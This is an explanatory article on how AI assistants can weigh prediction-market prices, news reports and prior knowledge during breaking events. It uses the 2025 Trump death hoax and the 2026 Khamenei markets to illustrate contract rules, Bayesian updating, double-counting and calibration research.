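# How AI assistants should use market odds, news reports and prior knowledge during breaking events

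## What an assistant has to go on when news breaks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine a language model with search tools and instructions from the developer. People ask them whether rumours about an unfolding event are true and what will happen next. To answer, an assistant can search for news reports, which may be sparse and contradictory in the first hours. It can also look up prices on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event occurs. People commonly read a price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract as a 30% chance, called the implied probability. The assistant can also use what the model learned in training to form a prior, which is an estimate of the event's probability before the new evidence, usually based on how often such events happen.

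These inputs do not always bear on the same question. A rumour about President Donald Trump over the Labor Day weekend of 2025 is a good first example, because all the inputs were available and the outcome is beyond dispute.

### A rumour and six contracts

On 26 August 2025 Trump sat through a three-hour televised Cabinet meeting, then went six days without a major public appearance, the longest such gap since he took office, according to Axios' *How Trump's quiet holiday weekend fueled a viral death hoax* (2025). Two days into the gap, USA Today asked Vice President JD Vance whether he was ready to take over. Vance said the president was in good shape, and added that in the event of "a terrible tragedy" the past 200 days had been good training. *How Donald Trump's untimely and untrue 'death' unfolded on social media* (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2025) traces the start of the rumour to that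 answer, which people shared without its reassuring half. On 29 August a post on X announced, without evidence, that Trump had died on Wednesday, and drew 13.8 million views. Google searches for "is Trump dead" peaked at 3 a.m. Eastern time the next day.

The evidence that Trump was alive was routine but much better. *President Donald Trump's Labor Day weekend was quiet* (Briceño, 2025) showed that the White House kept publishing the president's schedule and that news photographers recorded him coming and going. An Associated Press photograph from 30 August shows him walking at a golf club in Virginia. The rumor ended on 2 September, when Trump took questions in the Oval Office and a Fox News reporter asked how he had found out about the claims that he was dead.

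Meanwhile, people had been betting on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges. Molly White's *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president's demise* tracks the prices on both. Traders began with existing contracts that could stand in for a bet on the president's death, and over the weekend both exchanges opened new ones on whether Trump would be "out as President" by the end of the year. CryptoSlate's *Millions bet President Donald Trump is NOT DEAD* adds two Polymarket prices from 2 September.

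| Contract | Price during the rumour | What the president's death would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: Trump the first leader out of power in 2025 | about 5%, rising to 8.6% | paid Yes, unless another leader went first |
| Kalshi: Vance out as Vice President in 2025 | about 6%, rising above 15% | paid Yes, because Vance would become president |
| Kalshi: Trump out as President in 2025 | about 5% on 30 August, about 10% on 1 September | paid the last traded price |
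| Polymarket: Trump out as President in 2025 | opened near 10% on 1 September, then 7% to 11.5% | paid Yes |
| Polymarket: Trump removed under the 25th Amendment in 2025 | 7% on 2 September | possibly settled as No at once |
| Polymarket: Trump to resign on 2 September | under 1% | paid Yes |

The right-hand column comes from the resolution rules, which set the outcome that makes a contract pay, the source used to confirm it and the deadline. Most of the contracts' titles don't make these terms clear. The resignation contract also covered the case in which Trump "otherwise ceases to be president", according to the copy of its rules at Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trading. The 25th Amendment contract covers the removal of a president who is unable to serve, and may settle as No if the president leaves office for any other reason, according to Struct's copy. Its price still rose, which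 was not necessarily unreasonable, because some of the rumours were about a stroke.

Kalshi's contract on Trump leaving office is the strangest of the six. Let *d* be the chance that Trump dies in office before the deadline and *q* the chance that he leaves in some other way. A Yes contract bought at price *p* pays a dollar with probability *q*, roughly *p* with probability *d*, and otherwise nothing. The fair price therefore satisfies *p* = *q* + *dp*, so *p* = *q* / (1 − *d*), which is the chance that Trump resigns or is removed, given that he does not die. A trader who became certain of Trump's death had no reason to pay more for the contract, yet its price doubled. White suspects that many bettors do not read the fine print, which seems likely, though fears of a disabling illness could account for some of the rise.

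The timing also makes these prices a poor source of news. Kalshi's price kept climbing for two days after the Associated Press had its photograph on 30 August. The exchanges gave no early warning either, because they listed the new contracts only after the rumour had spread widely. The founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, writing in Asterisk (2026), sees this as a general limit of public markets, because a story must already be large to attract enough traders for a useful price. Such markets can help people monitor known risks but rarely reveal new ones.

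### From order book to payout

Unless a special clause applies, a contract on either exchange ends up worth one dollar or nothing. Traders set the price, not a bookmaker. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* explains that the exchange pairs a buyer of Yes at 70 cents with a buyer of No at 30 cents, and whoever is right gets their combined dollar.

The order book lists the unmatched offers to buy and sell at each price. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* gives an example in which the best bid for Yes is 71 cents, for 75,000 contracts, and the best ask is 74 cents, for 5,010 contracts. The three-cent difference is the bid-ask spread. The quantities are the book's depth, which is much smaller on the selling side in this example. About $3,700 buys every contract offered at 74 cents, and the next buyer has to pay more. In a thin market, one with very few standing offers, a far smaller sum will move the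 price, which makes manipulation easier.

"The price" of a contract can mean several things. Polymarket's documentation gives the example of a contract with a best bid of 34 cents and a best ask of 40. Someone who wants to buy immediately pays 40 cents. The midpoint, which the site displays as the probability, is 37%. The last trade might have been at either price, or at another one if it happened an hour ago. When the spread exceeds ten cents, Polymarket displays the last trade instead of the midpoint. If traders withdraw their offers when news breaks, the spread widens, and the displayed figure may then be from before the news. An assistant that copies the percentage without the spread and the time of the last trade cannot tell whether the figure predates the news.

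Small price changes are hardest to interpret in cheap contracts, such as those on Trump. Dubach reports in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* that the median spread on Polymarket was about 4% for contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, and 13% to 18% for those below ten cents. These percentages are probably shares of the price. If so, the gap between the bid and ask on a seven-cent contract is about a cent, and a move from 7% to 8% may mean very little.

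Polymarket's year-end contract on Trump named "a consensus of credible reporting" as its source, according to Struct. Kalshi's *LEAVEOFFICE*, its general terms for such contracts, lists accepted news organisations, among them Reuters, the Associated Press and Fox News. Markets of this kind use news reports to decide what happened. Their traders also watch the same reports that an assistant would find by searching, so a price and a headline that agree are often the same piece of evidence.

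These rules mattered six months later, when a similar rumour was true. Early on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and unconfirmed reports soon followed that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was dead. Kalshi had a contract called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", which drew more than $54 million in trades, according to Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026). It had the same death clause as the contract on Trump. *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem* (O'Boyle, 2026) describes how Kalshi responded. Kalshi kept the market open and on its front page. It issued a clarification saying that a death would settle the contract at the last price before "confirmed reports", which would have let the rumour itself set the payout. It then posted on X that the odds of Khamenei's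 removal had reached 68%, and repeated the rule there. A second clarification moved the cut-off back to the last price before the death itself. Kalshi eventually settled at the price from before the strikes, a little under 2%, and lost $2.2 million on refunds.

Polymarket's contract paid Yes. An assistant that gave the 68% as the chance that Khamenei was gone would have been quoting a contract that was never going to pay out in full if he died. *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, from the newsletter Next Event Horizon, notes that neither exchange had priced the event above 2% the night before, and concludes that we still need the news.

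### What the model knows without looking

A language model is trained on text that ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. Its developer releases it some time later, and people then use it for months. On the night when searches about Trump peaked, no assistant in use ran on a model trained on text from that week. An assistant without search could not have determined whether the president was alive, however carefully it reasoned, because its training data would have been the same in either case.

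Training does supply a prior. Cliff Lampe, a professor of information whom Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe interviewed, recalled premature rumours of the deaths of Stalin, Fidel Castro and Ayatollah Khomeini, and there have been similar rumours about Kim Jong Un and Vladimir Putin. Given that record, and how unlikely any given person is to die in a given week, an assistant should start from a low probability, but not from zero, as the reports about Khamenei showed. Nor should it accept a death because the user takes it for granted. A user who asked on 31 August 2025 when Trump's funeral would be was relying on the false premise that he had died, and an assistant without search had no recent evidence with which to correct it.

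The usual remedy is retrieval. The assistant turns the user's question into a search query, a search tool returns documents, and the software gives the model passages from them along with the question. This doesn't permanently change the model, and its answer can be no more current than the passages. Dates matter because rumours come back. On 3 September 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) addressed a claim that the entertainment account Pop Base had announced the president's death at 80. There was no evidence of any such post. IBTimes UK's *Is Donald Trump Dead?* (2026) reports that the White House angrily dismissed the talk, which a routine notice of a Vance press briefing had helped set off. An assistant searching that week could easily have found PolitiFact's summary from the year before, which says that the president is alive and spoke at the White House on "Sept. 2", without giving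 the year. The assistant would then have reached the right conclusion from evidence that was a year old.

### Did it happen, or will it?

On 30 August 2025, the question "Is Trump dead?" already had an answer, which a photograph could supply, while "Will Trump leave office by 31 December?" could only be answered with a probability. People confuse the two kinds of question in conversation, and market prices make this easier because today's rumour can move a contract whose deadline is months away. A reply that Trump was probably alive, since markets gave only a 10% chance of an exit, would have used a four-month forecast to answer a question about that morning. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat proof that he was alive as an answer to the forecast. Trump's appearance on 2 September disproved the rumour but left the year-end question open, and a later snapshot by Quiver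 Quantitative (2025) still had Kalshi's contract at 7%.

A forecast is also hard to interpret without its deadline. At one point in 2026, Solflare's *Donald Trump out as President?*, a page that relays Kalshi's contracts, showed a 6% chance that Trump would leave office before August, 14% before 2027, 31% before 2028 and 42% before the term ends in January 2029.

The closest thing to a market price on whether Trump had died was Polymarket's same-day contract, which would have paid out on his death and was trading below 1%. But by then reporters already knew that he was due to speak at two o'clock.

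Both sorts of question can take a probability for an answer, and there are standard ways to judge a set of such answers once the outcomes are known. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. It takes many forecasts to check. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and for *N* forecasts it is

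(1/*N*) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

For example, Polymarket opened at about a 10% chance that Trump would leave office in 2025. He didn't, so the squared error was (0.10 − 0)² = 0.0100. Kalshi reached 15% on Vance ceasing to be vice president that year, which didn't happen either, so the error was (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225. On the eve of the strikes, Polymarket gave Khamenei's exit a 1% chance, and it happened, so the error was (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801. The average is 0.3375, nearly all of it from the Khamenei forecast, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. This doesn't show that 1% was a bad forecast, because events with a true chance of 1% happen about once in a hundred times, and three outcomes are far too few to judge by.

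An assistant also needs more than good calibration. Suppose that one in twenty rumours of a leader's death is true. An assistant that gave every such rumour a 5% probability would be perfectly calibrated, but it would have told its users the same thing about Trump in August 2025 as about Khamenei in February 2026. Its Brier score would be 0.0475, and it could bring that score towards zero only by telling the true rumours from the false ones.

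## The theory of combining prices, reports and priors

To tell a true rumour from a false one, an assistant has to revise its estimate as evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule gives the size of each revision. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

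The numbers in this example are illustrative. A user asks whether a leader has died today, and the assistant starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. It then finds a viral post announcing the death. Such posts are three times as likely when the leader has died as when the leader is alive, so the ratio is 3. An hour later, a news agency reports the death. If the agency would have reported a death by now 80% of the time when the leader has died, and 0.4% of the time when the leader is alive, the ratio is 80 / 0.4 = 200. A second agency with the same record then confirms the death from its own sources.

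| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Viral post | 3 | 3 to 1,000 | 0.3% |
| First agency's report | 200 | 600 to 1,000 | 37.5% |
| Second agency's independent report | 200 | 120,000 to 1,000 | about 99% |

The probability is only 37.5%, even though the agency makes so few mistakes, because the claim started at odds of 1,000 to 1 against, and the post and the report together multiply the odds in its favor by 600. Actual likelihood ratios have to come from records of how often early reports prove wrong.

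The news agency's silence is also evidence. On the same figures, the agency would still have published nothing by now 20% of the time if the leader had died and 99.6% of the time if not, a ratio of about 0.2. An hour of silence after the post would therefore lower the odds of death to 0.6 to 1,000, below where they stood before the post. This inference is weaker for a closed state, where an agency may need days to learn of a death. A dated photograph of the leader out walking, like the one the Associated Press took of Trump, has a ratio close to zero and outweighs any number of posts.

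### Copies and confirmations

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one is calculated given the evidence already counted. Suppose two more accounts repost the viral claim word for word. They would have done so whether or not the leader was dead, so the ratio for each repost is 1. An assistant that treats the three posts as three separate reports multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and gets 2.6% instead of 0.3%. The error is small until the first agency reports. The odds then become 5,400 to 1,000, and the assistant gives an 84% chance of death when the evidence supports 37.5%.

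Agencies also copy one another. If the second agency only repeats the first, the probability stays at 37.5% instead of rising to near 99%. Many cases fall in between. Suppose the second agency makes a few calls of its own, and would repeat the first report 90% of the time if it were true and 50% if it were false. The ratio is then 1.8, and the probability rises to 52%. An assistant needs to find out where each outlet got its story, because ten search results that all cite one agency amount to one report.

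*Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) assigns a single joint likelihood ratio to everything that traders know. It does not assume that the traders' clues are independent, because a large number of independent clues would settle any question. An assistant that does assume independence can become nearly certain of almost anything by collecting enough news reports.

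### When a price is fresh evidence

Traders read the news, so a price can already reflect a report. Suppose a contract pays if the leader has died by tonight, which is exactly the user's question, and it trades at 1 cent when the first agency's report comes out. If the report multiplies the odds by 200, odds of 1 to 99 become a probability of 67%, and traders who do this calculation will move the price to 67 cents. An assistant that then finds both the price and the report might start from 67% and multiply the odds by 200 again. It would reach 99.8% by counting one agency's report twice.

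To avoid counting the report twice, the assistant can either update the price from before the report on the report, or use a later price and leave the report out. Either way, it has to know when the report first appeared and when the last trade took place. If the report appeared at 9:10, a last trade at 9:02 cannot reflect it, but one at 9:40 probably does if people were trading actively in the meantime.

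The same arithmetic also shows how much weight traders gave to a piece of news, if we divide the odds after the news by the odds before it. For example, FutureSearch's founder writes in Asterisk that when the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, the forecast chance of a US recession that year rose from about 25% to about 35%. The odds therefore rose by a factor of 1.6.

Sometimes a price moves further than the news seems to justify. If the contract on the leader had gone to 80 cents, traders would have multiplied the odds by 396, about twice what the agency's report warrants. Some traders may know something that isn't public, or they may trust the agency more than the assistant does, in which case the extra rise contains no new facts. Ottaviani and Sørensen similarly distinguish information, which is correlated with what happened, from prior opinion, which is not. An observer should update on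 other people's information but not on their prior opinions. A price mixes the two, and their model shows that an observer cannot easily separate them.

Their main result is that a price moves less than it should in response to news. Suppose Italy plays Denmark in a final, and traders are more optimistic about Italy the further south they live. Each trader can spend only a limited amount. Good news about Italy raises the price of Italian contracts, so the southerners' money buys fewer of them, while the northerners' money buys more Danish ones. For the market to balance, some northerners have to switch to Italy, and the price rises only as far as these more sceptical traders will pay.

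The effect can be large. If traders' priors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the paper's equation makes the odds implied by the price equal to the square root of the likelihood ratio. News with a ratio of 9 should move an observer from 50% to 90%, but it moves the price from 50 cents to only 75. Traders' priors on whether a leader died this morning would normally be much closer together, which shrinks the effect. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) adds later rounds of trading and finds that the price then keeps drifting in the direction of its first move. So a price from a few minutes after a report may reflect only part of it, and neither of the two remedies above is exact.

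### Is a price a probability?

All of this treats the price as somebody's probability. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that economists had been doing this without a formal argument, and worked out what one could infer from a price in a very simple market. The traders have fixed budgets and different beliefs, and care only about their average winnings. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies spends their whole budget on Yes, and everyone else spends theirs on No.

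At a price of 75 cents, a No contract costs 25 cents. Every Yes needs a matching No, so traders must be spending three dollars on Yes for every dollar on No. If budgets have nothing to do with beliefs, three-quarters of the traders are therefore buying Yes. In general the price π satisfies

π = the share of traders whose belief is above π

The price shows what share of traders hold beliefs above it, but not how far their beliefs are from it. Manski's example was a contract on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003, which stood at 75 cents in October 2002, before the Iraq war. The 75% of traders who were buyers might all have believed the probability was just over 75% while everyone else believed it was 0%, which gives an average belief of about 56%. Or the buyers might have been certain and the others just below 75%, for an average of about 94%. For a price π, the average belief can lie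 anywhere between π² and 2π − π².

Manski adds that the range is narrow for prices near zero or one. This is true in percentage points, but it is little help to anyone checking a rumour. At 10 cents, roughly what the Trump contracts cost at the height of the rumour, the average belief could be anything from 1% to 19%, and the odds at the top of that range are 23 times those at the bottom.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the result depends on traders staking everything they have. In their basic model, traders are cautious in a specific way known as log utility, under which a 10% gain in wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys

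*y* × (*q* − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. The amount is proportional to the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales balance only when the gaps above the price cancel those below it, and this happens when the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, it equals the average weighted by wealth.

Under other attitudes to risk, the price was typically within a point of the average belief when beliefs spanned ten percentage points. The gap grew when people disagreed more, and it was largest near 0 and 1. Less cautious traders pushed prices towards 50 cents, and more cautious ones pushed them towards the extremes.

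On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls showed that about 62% of people expected him to win. Under every combination of assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, the average belief about his chance of winning that fits both figures lies between 54% and 59%. They also looked at a free contest in which about 1,300 people gave a probability for each American football game. The average answer was close to the price on a real-money exchange, though prices were a little further from 50%. They conclude that Manski had described a worst case, whereas Manski had suggested that it might be the best case.

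Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also explains the puzzle by risk aversion and the spread of beliefs. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that, for traders who share one attitude to risk, prices equal average beliefs if and only if that attitude is log utility. Equality is therefore a special case, and the practical question is how far prices usually are from average beliefs. For an election contract at 55 cents, Wolfers and Zitzewitz have the stronger argument, since few people bet their whole budget on one contract. The question is much less settled for a rumour, where the price is a few cents and traders disagree widely. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves advise caution under both conditions.

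A recent laboratory experiment complicates both sides' accounts. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin had participants trade a contract that paid out if a hidden state was blue rather than red. Each participant got a private clue, and some clues revealed the state. They put more cautious and less cautious people in separate markets, and theory predicted that prices would differ by 9 to 15 points. When people traded continuously and could see one another's offers, as on Kalshi and Polymarket, the difference stayed below four points, and prices ended up fairly close to the average belief that the clues justified. In a market that cleared all orders at once, prices stayed closer to 50.

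More worryingly, the participants' own beliefs moved towards the price and away from something they knew. In the continuous markets, those whose clue proved that the state was red gave blue a 4% chance on average before trading and 13% afterwards. Those with proof of blue lowered their estimate for blue from 98% to 90%. An assistant makes the same mistake if it has a dated photograph of a living leader but shifts its answer towards a market price.

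### What fees, waiting and fear do to a price

The simple models leave out trading costs, which matter a lot for a contract worth a few cents. Suppose Yes costs 2 cents and the exchange charges 1 cent per contract. A buyer expects a profit only if they think the chance is above 3%, and a seller only if they think it is below 1%. Traders whose estimates fall between 1% and 3% have no reason to trade, so the price can stay at 2 cents while informed opinion shifts within that range.

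Having to wait for the payout has a similar effect. Suppose everyone agrees the true chance is 1%, the contract has four months left, and Yes costs 2 cents. A trader could correct the price by buying No at 98 cents, for an average return of 1.0% by the deadline. A savings account at 4% a year would pay 1.3% over the same period with less trouble. With three years left, a trader who wants 4% a year would pay no more than 88 cents for No, so enthusiasts could keep Yes as high as 12 cents without such traders betting against them. Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes.

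Some market prices cannot go low enough to match a very small prior. Kalshi's *Appendix A*, which contains the terms for one family of contracts on people leaving their posts, sets the smallest price step at one cent. The lowest price above zero therefore corresponds to a probability of 1%, ten times the prior in the example about the leader.

Prices can also differ from probabilities because traders use contracts as insurance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets, which is often false in a crisis. An importer who would lose heavily in a war might sensibly pay 30 cents for a contract with a 25% chance of paying a dollar, because the money would arrive when the business most needed it. If enough traders are in that position, the price will exceed the probability even though they all know the true odds.

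### The contract and the user's question

Even a fairly priced contract may cover a different event from the one the user is asking about. If the user asks whether a leader has died, the price of a contract on the leader being "out of office by December" also reflects the chance that the leader will resign, be removed or die later. An assistant has to subtract that chance before using the price to judge whether the leader is already dead.

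Let *d* be the chance that the leader has already died, and *h* the chance that a leader who is still alive will leave office before the deadline for any reason. If death makes the contract pay, a fair price is

*p* = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*, which gives *d* = (*p* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

Suppose that the contract cost 5 cents before the rumour and costs 10 cents now. The earlier price is a reasonable estimate of *h*, which makes *d* 5.3%, about half the 10% implied by the current price. But the rumour may also have convinced people that the leader is ill and likely to resign. If *h* has risen to 8%, *d* is 2.2%, and if it has risen to 10%, *d* is zero. We cannot tell from the price alone which value of *h* is right.

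For contracts that exclude death, such as Kalshi's on Trump and Khamenei, the price has even less to do with *d*. Kalshi's terms also distinguish leaving, resigning and retiring, so reaching the end of a term in office counts as leaving but not as resigning. A contract can depend on when the person announces their departure, when they submit a resignation, when it takes effect or when they actually leave. If the contract doesn't specify, the effective date applies. Suppose a president announces on 1 December that they will step down on 15 January. A year-end contract based on the announcement pays in full, while one based on the effective date should fall towards zero, although both might have the same headline.

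Khamenei's death tested several of these designs at once. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* compares contracts on four exchanges. PredictIt's contract was on whether Khamenei would vacate office by 1 May, and it paid Yes. A contract on the exchange Gemini (unrelated to Google's assistant) was on whether he would *remain* supreme leader through 31 March, so the same death settled it as No. An assistant that collected these prices without reading the questions would have thought they contradicted each other.

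Polymarket traders bet on whether Khamenei would be out by 28 February, then disagreed over whether news reports had amounted to a consensus by that date. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that more than $115 million in bets were still awaiting a decision on 3 March. Any price on that contract in early March reflected how traders expected the dispute to end, so it was no guide to whether Khamenei was alive.

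Kalshi has since changed its general rulebook and, according to Breen, may now halt trading when it reasonably believes that the subject of a contract has died or is about to die. Users are most likely to ask at that moment, and an assistant may then find a price that stopped moving before the news broke.

The gap between contract and question may widen further on American exchanges. In June 2026 their regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed a rule on contracts that touch on war, assassination and similar subjects. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets*, a law firm's memo, explains that an "out of office" contract would have to pay only on lawful departures, such as an election loss, a resignation or a removal, because otherwise it could serve as a bet on an assassination. The commission approved a final rule on 4 December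 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). If that rule keeps the requirement, prices on these contracts will be little help in judging whether someone has killed a leader.

### Averaging two probabilities

Suppose a contract matches the question, and the assistant's own estimate is 2% while the price is 50 cents. The linear average is (2% + 50%) / 2 = 26%. The logarithmic average, also called geometric pooling, uses the odds instead. The assistant's odds are 1 to 49 and the market's are 1 to 1. The square root of their product is 1 to 7, or 12.5%, which is less than half the linear average.

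Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear averaging can be justified as a fair procedure, because it gives each party a fixed say, but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. Dietrich and List favour the logarithmic average when both forecasters have the same information but interpret it differently. One reason is that the order of averaging and updating doesn't affect the result. Suppose the agency report with a ratio of 200 now arrives, and neither forecast has taken it into account. With the logarithmic average, an assistant gets 96.6% whether it averages the forecasts before or after updating on the report. With the linear average, it gets 98.6% if it averages first and 89.9% if it updates first, so if it receives several reports in an hour, its answers will depend on when it averages.

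One overconfident forecast can dominate a logarithmic average. If the assistant wrongly puts the chance at 0.01% while market odds imply 50%, the logarithmic average is 1% and the linear average is 25%. Linear averaging also makes sense when one forecast is well informed, the other adds nothing, and the assistant cannot tell which is which.

Both kinds of average can understate the combined evidence when forecasters know different things. If two people with separate evidence each raise their probability for a claim from 1% to 30%, their combined evidence supports a figure far above 30%, but either average gives exactly 30%. For private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying instead of averaging. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that linear averages are under-confident and describes a trade-off in how they represent private and shared information.

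An assistant and a market usually share some of their evidence and not the rest. If their separate pieces of evidence are independent of each other, Bayes' rule gives

combined odds = assistant's odds × market's odds / odds on the shared evidence alone

The division keeps shared information from being counted twice. If the assistant and the traders behind the same two forecasts, 2% and 50%, share only a prior of 0.5% (odds of 1 to 199), the combined odds are about 4 to 1, or 80%. This is higher than either forecast because the assistant and the traders had separate reasons to raise the prior.

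If the traders have read everything the assistant has read, the shared evidence supports 2% and the formula gives 50%, which is the market price. This is probably the usual case for an assistant that relies on public news, provided the price is recent and the market is working properly. If instead the last trade took place before the leader appeared on live television, and the assistant has seen the broadcast, the price adds no information and the answer is 2%.

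The same pair of numbers can therefore justify a forecast of 2%, 50% or 80%, depending on who had seen what. An assistant can partly infer this by comparing the times of trades and reports, but it can't see what traders have read or know privately. Builders of hybrid forecasts, which combine a model's probability with a market's, can instead use past forecasts to learn how much weight to give each.

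## What trading records show about market accuracy

Kalshi and Polymarket publish their trades, so researchers can compare past prices with outcomes and estimate how much weight to give a price. The most favorable result comes from a study Kalshi released in August 2026, in which its own researchers used public data to score its prices from 2021 to mid-2026. *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the prices had a Brier score of 0.02 just before trading closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026) puts the sample at 2.24 million resolved markets.

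Both results are far better than the 0.25 you would get by answering 50% every time, but the 0.02 is so low in large part because of when the researchers measured it.

### Why the last price scores so well

On the eve of the strikes, Polymarket's odds of Khamenei's exit were 1%, which scored almost as badly as a forecast can. Once news agencies had confirmed his death, anyone still trading such a contract would have paid nearly a dollar, and a trade at 99 cents has a squared error of only 0.0001. A study that scores only the last trade would count this as a near-perfect forecast, even though the outcome was already known.

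Nobody can know in advance when a contract's last trade will be. A contract with a December deadline may trade until then, or it may close in March because the event has happened. A user who asks about it in March can't tell whether trading will end in an hour or in nine months.

Easy questions also lower the score. If only 2% of contracts pay out, a forecaster who answers 2% every time scores about 0.02. Lopsided contracts are very common on Kalshi. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices from the exchange for *Makers and Takers*, a University College Dublin study, and about two-thirds were 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more.

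Bürgi and colleagues also found that the average gap between price and outcome shrank a little each day over the last ten days of trading, until the final day, when it dropped steeply. Prices of contracts on company earnings also became more accurate as the announcement approached, but less sharply. According to *Financial Prediction Markets*, they pointed to the right result 68% of the time a week before the announcement and 77% of the time the day before.

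Hoffman writes that Kalshi's scores are about as good as those of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. Brier scores depend so much on the difficulty of the questions that this comparison means little unless both groups answered the same questions at the same time. The differences within Kalshi's study are more informative. Prices were most accurate on elections and economic indicators, and less accurate on sports and on which words Trump would say next.

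### Political prices sit too close to 50%

It is more useful to take contracts at a fixed time before closing and check whether those at each price pay out as often as the price implies. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) does this for both exchanges. The first version, from February 2026, covered 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts. The revised version covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, up to the end of 2025.

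Le sorted the trades by subject, by time left until the contract closed and by size. For each group, Le then fitted the equation

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds implied by the price

When *a* is zero, the equation amounts to raising the odds implied by the price to the power *b*. If *b* is 1, prices match frequencies. If it is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so that favourites are too cheap and outsiders too expensive. If it is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are some of the values of *b* for Kalshi:

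| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours before closing | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Prices for most subjects are too close to 50% when the deadline is far away. In politics they stay that way almost to the end. A political contract priced at 70 cents one week before closing implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power 1.83 corrects the price and gives odds of about 4.7, or a chance of roughly 83%. Polymarket's political prices are also too close to 50%, with an average exponent (*b*) of 1.45.

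Le suggests that committed partisans on both sides keep prices in political markets close to 50%, though trading records alone cannot confirm this. The explanation fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, in which prices respond too little to news when traders start with very different opinions. Prices of weather contracts are instead too extreme in the last two days of trading, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast.

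For the Trump contracts, at 10 cents with four months to run, the same correction with a *b* of 1.73 turns the implied 10% into about 2%. But this leaves out *a*, and it assumes that prices during a rumour behave like political prices in general, most of which come from ordinary days. "Politics" may also be too broad a category. Le found that *b* for contracts on the Trump administration ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left, and where *b* was below 1, prices were too extreme.

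In Kalshi's political markets, large trades took place at less accurate prices than small ones. The value of *b* was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. This is unexpected because finance textbooks treat large trades as a sign that the trader knows something, which should make prices more accurate. Other subjects showed little or no such gap. On Polymarket the gap was smaller, and it was no longer statistically reliable once Le accounted for trades in the same market sharing an outcome. An assistant therefore has no good reason to treat a large political bet as evidence that the bettor knows something.

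These studies are also less precise than their size suggests, because even a million trades on one election all depend on a single result. When Le grouped the trades by event, the margins of error grew about fiftyfold and roughly half of the variation in *b* turned out to be noise, but the finding about politics still held.

*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, reaches a similar conclusion from 1,875,570 daily prices in 188,509 Polymarket markets. It reports an overall *b* of 1.112. Prices were too close to 50% in every subject, and more so at long horizons. After a correction for related markets, the results for two of the horizon bands were no longer statistically significant.

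However, the thesis appears to contradict Le, who finds that calibration is worst in politics. The thesis uses a skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on a simple baseline, usually the overall frequency of the event. Polymarket's prices improved on the baseline by 39.8% overall, 26.4% in sports and 56.5% in politics, which was the best subject.

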